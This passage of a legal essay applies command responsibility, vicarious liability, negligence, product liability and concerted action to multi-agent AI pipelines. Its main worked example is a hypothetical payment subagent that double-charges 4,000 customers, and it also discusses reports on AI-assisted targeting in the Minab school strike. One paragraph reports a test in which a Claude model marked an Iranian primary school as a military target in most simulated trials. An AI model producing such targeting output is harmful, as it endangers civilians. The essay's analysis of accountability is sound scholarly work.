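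The Bemba trial judges also treated intermediaries who prevent a commander from exercising control as evidence that the commander lacks it. An orchestration provider could be such an intermediary if every instruction and alert passed through its software and the retailer saw only what the provider chose to forward. This is an analogy, since the judges were discussing people in armed forces.

### Programmers and developers as superiors

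Scholars disagree about who counts as a superior when the subordinate is a machine. Buchan and Tsagourias define the group narrowly. They argue that an army's own programmers are most unlikely to have effective control over a cyber weapon, even though they write its code before the launch and often update it during the operation. The programmers do not choose the targets or objectives or decide when to launch or withdraw the weapon, and their work normally supports the commander's control without interrupting it.

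A programmer outside the chain of command can become a superior only when the programmer supplies the scenarios that determine how the weapon operates, and the commander decides when and where to use it but accepts the programming without question. Both then have effective control. Buchan and Tsagourias expect this to be very rare, and they limit it to the programmer who makes the final programming decisions. They exclude manufacturers, developers, more junior programmers and the officials who authorise a weapon for military use, although other rules such as tort law may apply to them.

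Scharf and Bazzy apply command responsibility much more widely. They argue that developers, procurement officers and operators each act as a "de facto commander" over a different layer of an AI system. Their best argument is that by the time an officer sees a name, the designers have already made much of the choice of targets through the training data and the scoring rules. According to the reports they cite, Lavender scores people from 1 to 100 for their similarity to known militants, marks those above a threshold as possible targets, and initially flagged as many as 37,000 men.

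That argument shows that designers have a great deal of influence, but when the Čelebići judges upheld Delalić's acquittal, they held that influence alone was not enough. Scharf and Bazzy write that people far from the battlefield often have "greater influence over target selection" than field officers, yet they also accept the usual requirement of effective control. An engineer who left the project before the war may have shaped thousands of Lavender's recommendations without being able to stop any strikes.

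People who adjust the system while it is in use are in a different position, because they can shorten a day's list of targets by raising the system's threshold. One source quoted by Scharf and Bazzy said of Lavender that "the numbers changed all the time", because they depended on where the threshold was set. If the person who can raise it also has authority over the officers who approve strikes, the case for effective control is strong, whether their job title is commander or data scientist.

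Buchan and Tsagourias's narrow view therefore fits the cases better, but their list of excluded occupations is too rigid for commercial AI. A weapons manufacturer usually hands over its product, whereas a developer may run its model on its own servers, change it while customers are using it and suspend a customer's account. The power to suspend an account is probably not enough control after Halilović, but a developer that also operated the payment subagent, wrote its instructions and could halt it would have as much control as any payments firm. A court should look at what each company could do during the run.

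Scharf and Bazzy's other proposal is more promising for prosecuting people who have only influence. They suggest adapting accessory liability, which applies to those who help someone else commit a crime, to cover people who knowingly rely on AI systems in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely. Prosecutors would still have to prove what each person knew, but they would not have to argue that a developer commands anyone.

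### A weekend of wrong charges

Suppose the retailer's refund pipeline also handles exchanges. A customer returns an item and picks a replacement from an outside seller on the retailer's website, and the payment subagent charges the customer's card. One Saturday the bank becomes slow to confirm payments, and the subagent starts repeating charges that have already gone through. Between 4 p.m. on Saturday and 8 a.m. on Monday it charges 4,000 customers an extra €150 each, at a steady rate of 100 customers an hour. The total is €600,000. The seller that received the money has gone out of business, and nobody can recover it. (If the retailer still held the money, it would have to return it whoever was at fault.)

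The companies were in these positions:

- The orchestration provider had tested the pipeline three weeks earlier, and the payment subagent had charged some test accounts twice. An automatic alert went to the provider's engineers, who told nobody.
- Only the retailer could revoke the subagent's access to payments or approve changes to the live pipeline. None of its staff were watching over the weekend.
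- The payments firm could have corrected the subagent within a few days, but it never heard about the test.
- The developer knew from its own evaluations that its model sometimes repeats failed actions. It had not warned its customers.

A clerk who charged a card again without checking whether the first payment had gone through would be careless, so under the clerk test there is an underlying wrong. The table is based on the assumptions that a civil court accepts that test and that control means the power both to direct the subagent's work and to stop or correct it.

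| Company | Control | Knowledge | Available measures | Causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Yes. It decides what the subagent may charge for and can revoke access | No warning reached it. It "should have known" only if a careful retailer would have asked for test results or monitored payments | Insist on a successful test, limit repeat charges, revoke access | Strong. Revoking access would have stopped all later charges |
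| Orchestration provider | Doubtful. Its software sends the instructions, but it cannot halt a live run | Yes, it had notice of this fault | Pass on the alert, propose a change to the orchestrator | Depends on whether the retailer would have acted on the alert |
| Payments firm | Yes. It writes the standing instructions and can correct the software | No notice, but a careful firm might have tested for repeat charges | Test and correct the subagent | Strong, if the correction would have worked |
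| Developer | No. It does not direct payments | It knew of a general tendency, not of this fault | Warn customers, correct the model | Uncertain |

Under the Yugoslav tribunal's "had reason to know" test, probably none of the four companies is liable. The retailer and the payments firm had control but no warning, while the orchestration provider had a warning but little control. Command responsibility requires the same superior to have both, so a claim can fail when they are split between companies, even though the companies together knew enough and could have done enough. Under a "should have known" test, the retailer and the payments firm might both be liable.

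A claimant might use the Aleksovski judgment to argue that the orchestration provider also had control, if the retailer had suspended the pipeline every time the provider reported a serious fault. After Halilović, a court would probably require more than that.

### The same weekend with one fact changed

The result would change if the orchestration provider had forwarded the alert to the retailer's operations manager on the day of the test and the manager had ignored it. The retailer would then meet all four requirements for all 4,000 charges. Buchan and Tsagourias would not require separate proof of causation. They argue that a commander who detects a malfunction in the code and could correct it, but does not, has failed to exercise proper control, and that this failure itself links the commander to the crime.

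The orchestration provider would probably have done enough by forwarding the alert. Buchan and Tsagourias discuss a commander whose cyber weapon is inside a closed network, where nobody can adjust it or switch it off. Warning the enemy about the weapon may then be a necessary and reasonable measure. If a warning can be the required measure in war, it can surely also be the required measure between business partners, provided it goes to someone who will read it.

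Suppose the provider forwarded nothing, but its contract gave the retailer a login to a page with all the test results. The alert would have been available to the retailer, much like an unread log on its own server. That is probably enough for "had reason to know", though a court might ask whether anyone had told the retailer that the page existed.

The warning could also come during the weekend. At 10 p.m. on Saturday, a duty manager at the retailer reads ten complaints about double charges. By then the subagent has overcharged 600 customers by €90,000, and the warning doesn't make the retailer any more responsible for those charges. If it takes an hour to check the complaints and revoke access, another 100 customers lose money. If the manager does nothing, the retailer would be responsible for the remaining 3,300 charges, or €495,000.

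If the orchestration provider could halt the run from its own office, it would have control as well as knowledge and would be liable for the whole weekend under either test. The retailer's power to revoke access would not excuse the provider, because control need not be exclusive.

The developer might instead have released a corrected model ten days before the weekend, which the payments firm did not install. Buchan and Tsagourias give the example of new software that helps a cyber weapon distinguish civilian from military networks. A commander who has this software but fails to install it should have known that the old version was more likely to commit crimes. By analogy, the payments firm should have known about the repeated charges, at least if the developer's release notes described the problem. Installing every update automatically is also risky, so Buchan and Tsagourias would require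 commanders to limit automatic updates so that none makes the weapon less able to comply with the law.

Finally, suppose the retailer did receive the alert but sold its online shop, including the pipeline, to a competitor on the Friday. The seller no longer had control when the charges began. The judges who sent Bemba's case to trial required control at least when the crimes were about to occur, so the seller would probably escape liability as a superior. However, Eboe-Osuji's reasoning about commanders who leave their posts would support holding it liable. The buyer had control all weekend, and its liability depends on whether the alert was in the files it took over.

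Courts have so far refused to hold new commanders responsible for crimes committed under their predecessors. Buchan and Tsagourias disagree, and would require a new commander who learns that a cyber weapon caused a past crime to have the weapon reassessed, reprogrammed or taken out of service. But the charges happened after the sale, so the buyer would not be answering for a predecessor's wrongs. Its position is closer to that of a commander who inherits a logic bomb, which is hidden code that does harm when certain conditions arise. The payment subagent's fault likewise did no harm until the bank slowed down. Buchan and Tsagourias think a new commander who learns of the bomb and knows it will cause a crime must try to stop it from going off.

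### Three ways to divide €600,000

Command responsibility has no rule for splitting compensation, because judges decide each superior's guilt separately. Buchan and Tsagourias write that the law apportions responsibility by the level of control each person exercised. In a criminal court, that level of control could affect how seriously judges view each person's failure, but it does not produce shares that add up to 100%. Two commanders can each serve a long sentence for the same massacre, but the customers can recover their €600,000 only once, so a civil court would need a separate rule for dividing that sum among the companies.

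Suppose a court finds all four companies at fault under ordinary civil law and assigns 40% of the fault to the orchestration provider, 35% to the retailer, 15% to the payments firm and 10% to the developer. The provider can have the largest share even if it was not a superior, because ignoring the alert was careless whether or not it controlled the subagent.

The simplest rule is that each company pays its own share. The provider owes €240,000, the retailer €210,000, the payments firm €90,000 and the developer €60,000. If the provider is insolvent and uninsured, the customers lose its share, and each receives €90 of the €150.

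Under joint and several liability, which many legal systems use at least in some cases, a customer can claim the full €150 from any company at fault, and that company can then recover part of it from the others. If the provider is insolvent, the other three have to cover its €240,000. If the law divides that amount in proportion to their own fault, 35 to 15 to 10, the retailer pays €350,000 in total, the payments firm €150,000 and the developer €100,000. If it does not, a retailer that paid every customer could recover only €150,000 from the other two and would bear the remaining €450,000.

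A legislature could also presume that the orchestration provider is responsible for the whole loss unless it proves that another company was at fault. The provider's software sits between the agents, so the provider is usually best placed to record what happened. If its logs prove that the payments firm and the developer were at fault, but it has no evidence about what the retailer knew or did, the provider pays €450,000 and the retailer pays nothing.

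| Company | Fault shares | Joint and several, provider insolvent, its share spread | Presumption, retailer's fault not proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration provider | €240,000 | €0 | €450,000 |
| Retailer | €210,000 | €350,000 | €0 |
| Payments firm | €90,000 | €150,000 | €90,000 |
| Developer | €60,000 | €100,000 | €60,000 |
| Total | €600,000 | €600,000 | €600,000 |

Joint and several liability is best for the customers, who did not choose the provider and may never have heard of it. They get their money back at once, and the companies can argue about shares among themselves. The main objection is that a company with a small share of the fault may have to pay for everyone. If the retailer and the payments firm also became insolvent, the developer would owe €600,000 despite having only 10% of the fault. A legislature could limit companies below some level of fault to their own share,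 but the customers would then bear more of the risk.

The presumption is more useful for settling disputes between the companies than for protecting customers. It gives the provider a strong reason to keep good records and pass on alerts. But it is worth little against an insolvent company unless that company had to carry insurance. If the retailer was free to withhold its own records, the presumption could also reward it for doing so, since the retailer would pay less when the provider could prove less. The provider should therefore be able to rebut the presumption by showing that another company held the missing evidence.

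### A graph for tracing fault

*Operational Agency* proposes organising the evidence for shares of fault as a graph of everyone and everything that contributed to a harm. The nodes are people, legal entities such as companies, and AI agents. An arrow between two nodes represents an instruction, a design choice or some other influence. Each arrow has a label describing what happened and a weight, such as light, moderate or heavy, that expresses how much the interaction matters for liability.

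The weight depends on whether the interaction gave the AI agent a legally problematic goal, whether the harm was foreseeable given what the agent could predict, and whether the interaction involved or exploited poor safeguards. These factors are evidence about the people and companies behind the agent.

The main example is an invented agent called CreatorBot. When a user asks it for a report on market trends, it creates subagents called ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The graph has arrows from the developer and the user to CreatorBot, and from CreatorBot to a ScraperBot. The developer's arrow is heavy if its files show that it rewarded CreatorBot mainly for collecting data quickly, that its logs contained warnings about probable infringement, and that the only safeguard was a list of known pirate sites. The user's arrow is light, particularly if the software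 never disclosed that it had created subagents. A user who knowingly tells CreatorBot to get around a competitor's access restrictions also gets a heavy arrow.

*Operational Agency* also applies the graph to real disputes. In *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, rental applicants alleged that an automated screening score led to unjustified rejections of Black and Hispanic people, especially those with government housing vouchers. In 2023 the court refused to dismiss the claims against a landlord, reasoning that landlords cannot outsource their fair housing obligations. SafeRent settled the following year and agreed to withhold its score for voucher applicants for five years, with some exceptions. The graph has one arrow for SafeRent's design of the score and another for the landlord's choice to use it. Because the case settled, no court decided how to divide the fault.

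The graph would help to separate the four companies' contributions to the weekend of wrong charges. *Operational Agency* suggests that a single internal email about a risk might justify a moderate weight, while repeated warnings that managers ignored for commercial reasons would justify a heavy one. The orchestration provider sent one alert, so its conduct points to a moderate weight. If the provider had designed the system so that alerts reached only its own engineers, some of the retailer's responsibility would shift to the provider, just as the CreatorBot user's ignorance counts against the developer.

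But the graph's arrows represent only things that happened, and the decisive fact about the weekend is that nobody sent a warning. An investigator would have to add an arrow for what the provider should have done, and nothing in the graph justifies adding it. The command responsibility cases are useful here because they identify who had a duty to act and what that person could have done.

The other weakness is that the weights are not percentages, so each company's share depends on the scale used to convert them. Suppose a court gives moderate weights to the orchestration provider and the retailer, and light weights to the payments firm and the developer. If a moderate weight counts as 2 and a light one as 1, the provider owes a third of the loss, or €200,000. If a moderate weight counts as 3 and a light one still as 1, the provider owes three eighths, or €225,000, on the same evidence. *Operational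 Agency* leaves the choice of scale open and presents the weights as a structure for a judge's or jury's assessment, which is a sensible limit on what the graph can do.

### Claude in the Maven system

A real chain of this kind came under scrutiny after a missile strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the day the US-Israeli war on Iran began. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) estimates that 120 children were killed. A UN mission counted 157 deaths in all, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

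The US military was using the Maven Smart System, an intelligence and targeting platform that runs on Palantir's software. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Stan reports that the platform ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In the terms of the refund pipeline, the military was the deployer, Anthropic was a developer, and Palantir was closest to the orchestration provider.

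Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg in June that he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike, which he called "a really terrible thing to happen". He added that this use of Claude did not violate Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

Most of what would matter to a court remains unknown or disputed. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that the location had changed, but nobody had adequately updated the military's intelligence record, and the error passed through the rest of the targeting process. An unreleased Pentagon review reportedly blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system (*Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike*, International Business Times UK, 2026). EconoTimes reported in October that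 the Pentagon's inquiry, still unpublished, left AI's role unresolved. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

The evidence on AI's part in choosing the school is even weaker. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site as a target. It also quotes the retired general David Petraeus, who believes a human made the final decision, but that is his opinion, not an investigation's finding. The UN mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, which is well short of a conviction. International Business Times' *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (2026) reports Iran's accusation that the United States used Maven and Claude in its military operations, but Iran is a party to the war.

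Models other than Claude may also have been involved. The US government stated in a lawsuit over one of Elon Musk's data centres that it had used Musk's model, Grok, for strikes on Iran, according to *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran*, an article in the left-wing outlet Truthout (Akram-Boshar, 2026). Without a record of which model produced which output, an investigator would not know which developer to question about Minab.

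Existing command responsibility law could apply to the officers involved, because their subordinates were people. Prosecutors would need to prove that a subordinate committed a crime, which would be difficult if everyone who approved the strike honestly believed the site was military. They would also have to show what the superiors knew about errors in the targeting records.

By contrast, nothing in these reports suggests that Anthropic could choose a target or call off a strike, so on the reported facts it would not be a superior under the control cases. Its lack of knowledge would matter less, because if it had had effective control, not knowing what Claude was doing would have been a poor defence under the "should have known" test.

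The human decision that Amodei mentioned is relevant to who had control, but its weight as evidence depends on how much time people had. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average. That average does not show how long anyone spent on the school, because several teams could have worked in parallel and officers may have reviewed many targets before the war. It is still a good reason to ask for records of the review before accepting that a human made a real choice.

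In November, the testing company Vals reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had marked an Iranian primary school as a military target in 69% to 72% of simulated trials (International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026)). The results would count as a warning to anyone who later used the same model to select targets, but they cannot show what Anthropic or the Pentagon knew in February, nine months earlier.

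## What other liability rules would decide

The 4,000 customers whom the refund pipeline overcharged would probably start with their contracts with the retailer and the card companies' rules on unauthorised payments, rather than command responsibility. They might get their €150 back that way without any argument about AI. If not, their lawyers would turn to tort law, which deals with civil wrongs outside contracts. Tort law already has several ways to make someone pay for harm that another person or a product helped to cause, so command responsibility is worth borrowing only if it adds to these.

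### Vicarious liability

An employer is vicariously liable only if the claimant proves that an employee, or someone in a similar position, committed a wrong in the course of the job. The employer is usually not liable for the wrongs of an independent contractor, who decides how to do the work.

This rule fits pipelines badly, because software cannot commit a legal wrong and the companies that supply subagents are usually independent contractors. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, addressed the problem in a statement on English law, published in final form on 7 July 2026 (Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). The statement does not bind courts, but judges are likely to consider it. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports the taskforce's conclusion that nobody can be vicariously liable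 for an AI tool, although an employer can be liable for a person who negligently misuses one. The orchestration provider might therefore be vicariously liable for the engineers who ignored the alert, but not for the orchestrator.

English law avoids this problem in a few relationships. An employer must provide a safe system of work and a hospital must treat its patients safely, and neither can escape these duties by giving the work to someone else. The taskforce thinks that an employer or hospital is likely to be liable if an AI system causes harm that the employer or hospital had a duty to prevent, even if it was not careless to use the system. A legislature could give retailers a similar duty over their customers' payments, so that customers would not have to show how the pipeline works.

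Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, proposes a much broader change. Courts would treat an AI system as a servant and hold its principal, the person or company behind it, strictly liable. Software has no money to pay damages, and the principal can train it better, buy insurance or use it less. Strict liability gives a company more reason to limit use than negligence law does, because it must also account for the damages that come with using the system more often, while courts deciding negligence mainly examine how carefully it acts.

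The hard part is identifying the principal. Lior prefers to ask who was best able to monitor, supervise and guide the AI system, rather than who gave it its task. If several companies had such control, they would be jointly and severally liable. In one of Lior's examples, a security robot runs over an infant in a shopping centre's car park. The shopping centre is the principal if it chose the robot's route and could monitor the robot, but the designer shares the liability if it knew of the malfunction and did not update the software.

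That exception makes knowledge relevant again under a rule that is supposed to work without fault. Lior's test for a principal also resembles effective control, so courts could use the war crimes cases to apply it. But without a knowledge requirement, the results are very different from those under command responsibility. The retailer and the payments firm could each owe the full €600,000 without having had any warning, while the orchestration provider, which was warned, might owe nothing because it could not stop the payment subagent.

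### Negligence and negligent supervision

A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and foreseeable harm that resulted from the failure. The careless company pays, and if several companies were careless, a court can usually divide the loss among them.

The overcharged customers' biggest obstacle may be proving that they were owed a duty of care. When carelessness causes only financial loss, English and American courts often refuse compensation unless the defendant had taken on a particular responsibility towards the person who lost money. The retailer probably had, since it handled the customers' payments. The developer had no dealings with them, so a court might reject the claim against it however careless it was.

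In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, comes from AB 316, a bill the governor signed in October 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The rule would probably apply to all four companies in the refund pipeline.

The section does not create a new claim. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and blame one another. A developer may not argue that its model acted on its own, but it may make the similar argument that nobody could have foreseen what the model would do. As in other negligence claims, the result may depend on how broadly a court describes the harm.

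The UK taskforce reaches a similar position without new legislation. It considers a developer or deployer highly likely to be liable for harm that an AI system causes autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce as saying that much will depend on the supervision "that is exercised or should have been exercised" over the system.

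Its final statement also discusses a relaxed test of causation, called material contribution. This test can apply if several parties breached their duties and contributed to a single harm, but no one contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. Suppose three retailers carelessly let their pipelines flood a payment service with repeat requests, and any two of the pipelines would have been enough to crash it. Under this test, none of the retailers could escape liability by arguing that the service would have crashed without its requests. The test fits less well if one company fails to send an alert and another has nobody to read it, because either failure alone was sufficient to cause the harm.

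Negligent supervision makes an employer liable for its own carelessness in controlling someone else. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an older edition of the American summary of tort law, has rules very close to command responsibility. Section 317 covers employees who act outside their jobs but are on the employer's premises or using its equipment. The employer must take reasonable care to control them if it has reason to know that it can, and knows or should know that it needs to. Under Section 414, a company that hires an independent contractor but keeps control over part of the work must use that control with reasonable care.

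The retailer is much like the company in section 414, because it kept the power to revoke the payment subagent's access. Both sections mainly cover physical harm, so they would not settle a claim for €150. But a court does not really need a special rule on supervision for software. People must take reasonable care with equipment as well as with employees, so a customer can argue, without calling the subagent anyone's subordinate, that the retailer used its software carelessly.

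### Product liability and its rule for components

Under product liability, the claimant must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused a kind of harm the law covers. The manufacturer then pays even if it was careful. American courts have not settled whether software is a product, although in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a companion chatbot proceed.

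The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved that date one day earlier. Products already on the market by then stay under the old rules.

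Many governments were late in turning the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported, less than four months before the deadline, that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while twelve other states had draft laws. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, found on 4 December that the Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament. A directive does not normally bind private companies until it becomes national law, so victims in a late country may have to rely on the older rules in the meantime.

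The directive would not help the overcharged customers. It provides compensation for death, injury, damaged property and the loss of personal data, but ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that it does not cover lost money. The same article reports that on 13 October JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear the losses if they gave an AI agent their login details. The refund pipeline's customers could claim under the directive only for a different kind of failure, for example if a subagent that collects photos of damaged goods deleted a customer's family pictures.

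In that case, under the component rule, if the photo subagent is a defective component of the pipeline, its supplier and the manufacturer of the whole pipeline can both be liable, and the customer can claim the full loss from either. The company that develops the pipeline or sells it under its own brand counts as the manufacturer. American law is narrower, generally holding suppliers liable only if their component is itself defective, or if they took a substantial part in integrating it and the integration made the finished product defective.

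The rule is harder to apply when an orchestrator picks a subagent from an online marketplace during a task. The directive makes a manufacturer responsible for components that it integrated or agreed to have integrated. Courts would have to decide whether the orchestration provider agreed to the subagent's integration by building software that makes such choices. They probably should find that it did, because the provider could have limited the orchestrator to approved suppliers.

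Product liability also covers harm that occurs when no agent is faulty, which command responsibility could not. Suppose one agent at a pharmacy resends a prescription when it gets no reply, and another treats each message as a new order, so a patient receives a double dose. Each agent works as specified, but the combined product is unsafe. The patient could claim against the product's manufacturer without showing that either agent did anything wrong.

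Under the directive, courts can also order companies to disclose documents in an understandable form, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer remains responsible for faulty updates, and for security updates it failed to supply, as long as it controls the software.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks rules like these need only targeted changes. On this view, AI mostly resembles traditional products, and courts already deal with uncertainty about what caused a harm, as in medical malpractice cases where nobody knows whether better treatment would have saved the patient. Herbosch finds special difficulties mainly in very complex systems and in systems that largely benefit people other than those paying for them.

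Among other changes, Herbosch proposes classifying inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. In American law, a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, and the manufacturer is liable however careful it was. For a design defect, claimants usually have to show that a safer design was feasible, which is very difficult for outsiders with an AI model. The change would make claims against developers easier, but it would not help if the fault lay in the payments firm's instructions or the retailer's settings. Herbosch is right that most of the legal questions are familiar, but a customer has to answer many more of them when the chain involves four companies.

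A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with claims based on fault by letting courts presume in some cases that a company's fault caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal, and the formal notice appeared on 6 October, as EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) records. The national rules of the 27 member states therefore still govern claims for carelessly caused financial loss.

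AI liability came up again in the European Parliament in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members called for a new law, while the centre-right argued that Europe needed less regulation.

### Concerted action and *Acting with AI*

People who cause harm together can each be liable for all of it. Section 876 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* applies this rule to someone who acts with another under a common plan to do wrong, who knowingly gives substantial help to another's breach of duty, or who substantially helps bring about a wrongful result while breaching a duty of their own. In *Simmons v. Homatas*, for example, a drunk customer caused a fatal crash after leaving a strip club. Illinois courts allowed claims against the club, whose staff had allegedly ejected him and had him drive away.

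The common plan among companies in a pipeline is normally a lawful one, such as processing refunds, and a business contract does not make each company liable for the others' mistakes. The rule becomes useful if one company knows that another is acting wrongfully and keeps helping. If the retailer had known that the payments firm was deliberately charging customers twice, and had kept sending it their card details, each could owe the full loss. The orchestration provider might be liable for helping while neglecting its own duty to pass on the alert, but the customers would still have to prove that it was negligent.

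In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) starts from section 876 and asks how a person and an AI agent together caused a harm. Yao compares their interaction with the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan jointly, without claiming that software shares a plan. Under this approach, a court would use the log to find the harmful step and ask whether it served a goal the user had set, whether the agent had permission for it, and whether it was risky enough to need confirmation.

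Yao applies this to a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The sponsorship served his goal, but he had not chosen that method. Yao therefore compares him to the client of an independent contractor, who is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. The developer or deployer may be liable instead, for letting the agent make large commitments without a spending limit or a request for confirmation.

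An employer is not vicariously liable when an employee abandons the job for a private purpose. Yao applies this rule to AI agents, so that if the harmful step has no connection to the user's goal, the user is not liable and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design. Lior disagrees, arguing that software has no private life and so can never act outside its job. Lior's position is simpler for victims, who would not have to argue over whether an agent had acted outside its job.

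The comparison with independent contractors is also incomplete. Software, unlike a human contractor, cannot be sued, so Yao needs a separate reason to make the developer or deployer pay. The missing safeguards provide that reason, and they amount to ordinary negligence or a design defect. Yao's more practical contribution is a design standard that would require agents to ask for confirmation before high-risk acts, disclose uncertainty, check that they are still pursuing the user's goal and keep tamper-evident logs. But the proposal is designed for one user and one agent. In a pipeline, the payment subagent gets its instructions from an orchestrator, and "the developer or deployer" could mean any of four companies.

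### The weekend of wrong charges under each rule

The table shows how the rules apply to the original version of the weekend, in which the orchestration provider received an alert and told nobody. The Lior and Yao rows are scholars' proposals, and the last row is an analogy.

| Rule | What the customers must prove | Who would probably pay | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability | An employee's wrong in the course of the job | The orchestration provider, for its engineers | The engineers may have owed the customers no duty over lost money |
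| Lior's strict liability | Control over the payment subagent, and the harm it did | The retailer and the payments firm, each for the full loss | The provider had the warning but may escape |
| Negligence | Duty, carelessness, causation and foreseeable harm | The retailer, if it should have monitored payments; possibly the provider and the payments firm | Limits on claims for lost money |
| EU product liability | A defect that caused a covered kind of harm | Nobody | Lost money is not covered |
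| Concerted action | A common plan to do wrong, or substantial help with a wrong | Probably nobody; possibly the provider | Nobody planned or knowingly helped with the wrong charges |
| Yao's proposal | A risky step without confirmation, shown by the log | The payments firm or the provider; possibly the retailer | Several companies share the roles of user, developer and deployer |
| Command responsibility, "should have known" | Control, a warning the company should have found, and failure to act | The retailer and the payments firm | A court must first accept software as a subordinate |

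### What command responsibility adds

Command responsibility centers on a continuing personal duty to find out what subordinates are doing and to intervene. This duty falls on whoever actually has the power to carry it out, and none of the other rules centers on quite the same duty. The duty to find out is much stronger under the Rome Statute's military rule than it was at the Yugoslav tribunal.

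Vicarious liability gives an employer a financial reason to supervise but does not require it to do so. Product liability depends on the product's condition, although the EU's rule on updates continues to apply while the manufacturer has control. Liability for concerted action requires more than standing by.

Negligent supervision already supplies most of that core. The duty can require a company to look for problems, lasts as long as the work does, and under sections 317 and 414 depends on a power to control. According to Pinsent Masons, the UK taskforce similarly thinks a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable for other people's misuse of AI unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the company neglected to use a power to stop the misuse. On this basis, and without relying on command responsibility, a court could hold the retailer liable for ignoring a forwarded alert.

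Negligence also covers some failures that command responsibility misses, such as the orchestration provider's failure to pass on the alert.

Command responsibility would most clearly add a personal duty for managers. In most negligence cases the company pays, and a manager who only failed to supervise often owes a duty to the employer rather than to the customers. Rules on responsible corporate officers apply to such managers only under certain statutes. Command responsibility would make the operations manager answer for ignoring the alert, even if the retailer had already repaid everyone. This would do little for a customer who wants €150 back, because the retailer is easier to sue and more likely to have the money.

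## Whether the doctrine is too strict or too lax

Command responsibility would mainly add a personal duty for managers to existing liability rules, and lawyers disagree about whether such a duty is fair. Some critics think the doctrine convicts superiors of crimes far worse than anything they did, while others think it lets too many superiors escape liability. Both groups write mostly about war crimes, but a legislature that copied the doctrine for AI pipelines could also copy its faults.

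### Convicting a negligent superior of an intentional crime

The legal scholar Mirjan Damaška argued in 2001 that the doctrine is too strict. A commander who carelessly fails to notice that soldiers are about to kill prisoners has been negligent, while the soldiers have committed murder. *Exploring justice in extreme cases* (Robinson, 2020) quotes Damaška's complaint that "a negligent omission has been transformed into intentional criminality". Spadaro notes that Allison Danner and Jenny Martinez described a similar gap in 2005, between the fault of superiors who merely failed to act and the crimes courts hold them responsible for. The gap is widest for genocide, which requires an intention to destroy a group, because a commander who should have known about a massacre may have had no such intention.

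Robinson takes these objections seriously but defends the "should have known" test. He argues that criminal negligence requires much more than a slip, because the accused must be doing something that obviously endangers others, such as driving or surgery, and must fall far below the expected standard of care. He adds that command responsibility treats the superior as an accessory, and that in most legal systems an accessory can be guilty without sharing the main offender's intention.

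His most original argument rests on how dangerous armies are. Officers train recruits to overcome their inhibitions against violence, and even well-trained forces on humanitarian missions have often committed serious crimes. A commander who doesn't bother to find out what such a force is doing may show more contempt for civilians than one who asks for reports, learns of a risk and hopes nothing happens.

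This persuasively answers the assumption that not knowing is always less blameworthy than knowing. The argument about accessories is weaker in practice. The trial judges found Bemba guilty of murder and rape, and few people outside the courtroom would have noticed that he was guilty only as a commander. Robinson also concedes that his account fails if fairness requires an accessory to have the same level of fault as the main offender, a rule that some American states profess to follow. A contribution to Opinio Juris' *Justice in Extreme Cases Symposium* (2021) adds that courts will probably stretch gross negligence to cover commanders who were merely exhausted or stressed.

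Judges can narrow the gap at sentencing. Rasim Delić, who had reason to know that his soldiers would treat captives cruelly, received three years. Bemba's original sentence was 18 years, but his trial judges had found that he actually knew of the crimes.

Robinson's defence does not apply well to a retailer, because it depends on the exceptional danger of armed forces. Soldiers are trained to kill, and a payment subagent is not. A legislature would need a comparable danger to justify convicting managers of other people's crimes for negligence. An AI agent that sets drug doses in a hospital might be dangerous enough, but one that issues refunds would not.

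### Guilt without a contribution to the crime

Robinson's separate objection to the Yugoslav tribunal's cases concerns causation rather than negligence. He sees a "culpability contradiction" in them, because the judges accepted that nobody should be guilty of a crime to which they did not contribute, yet convicted superiors as parties to their subordinates' crimes without requiring any contribution.

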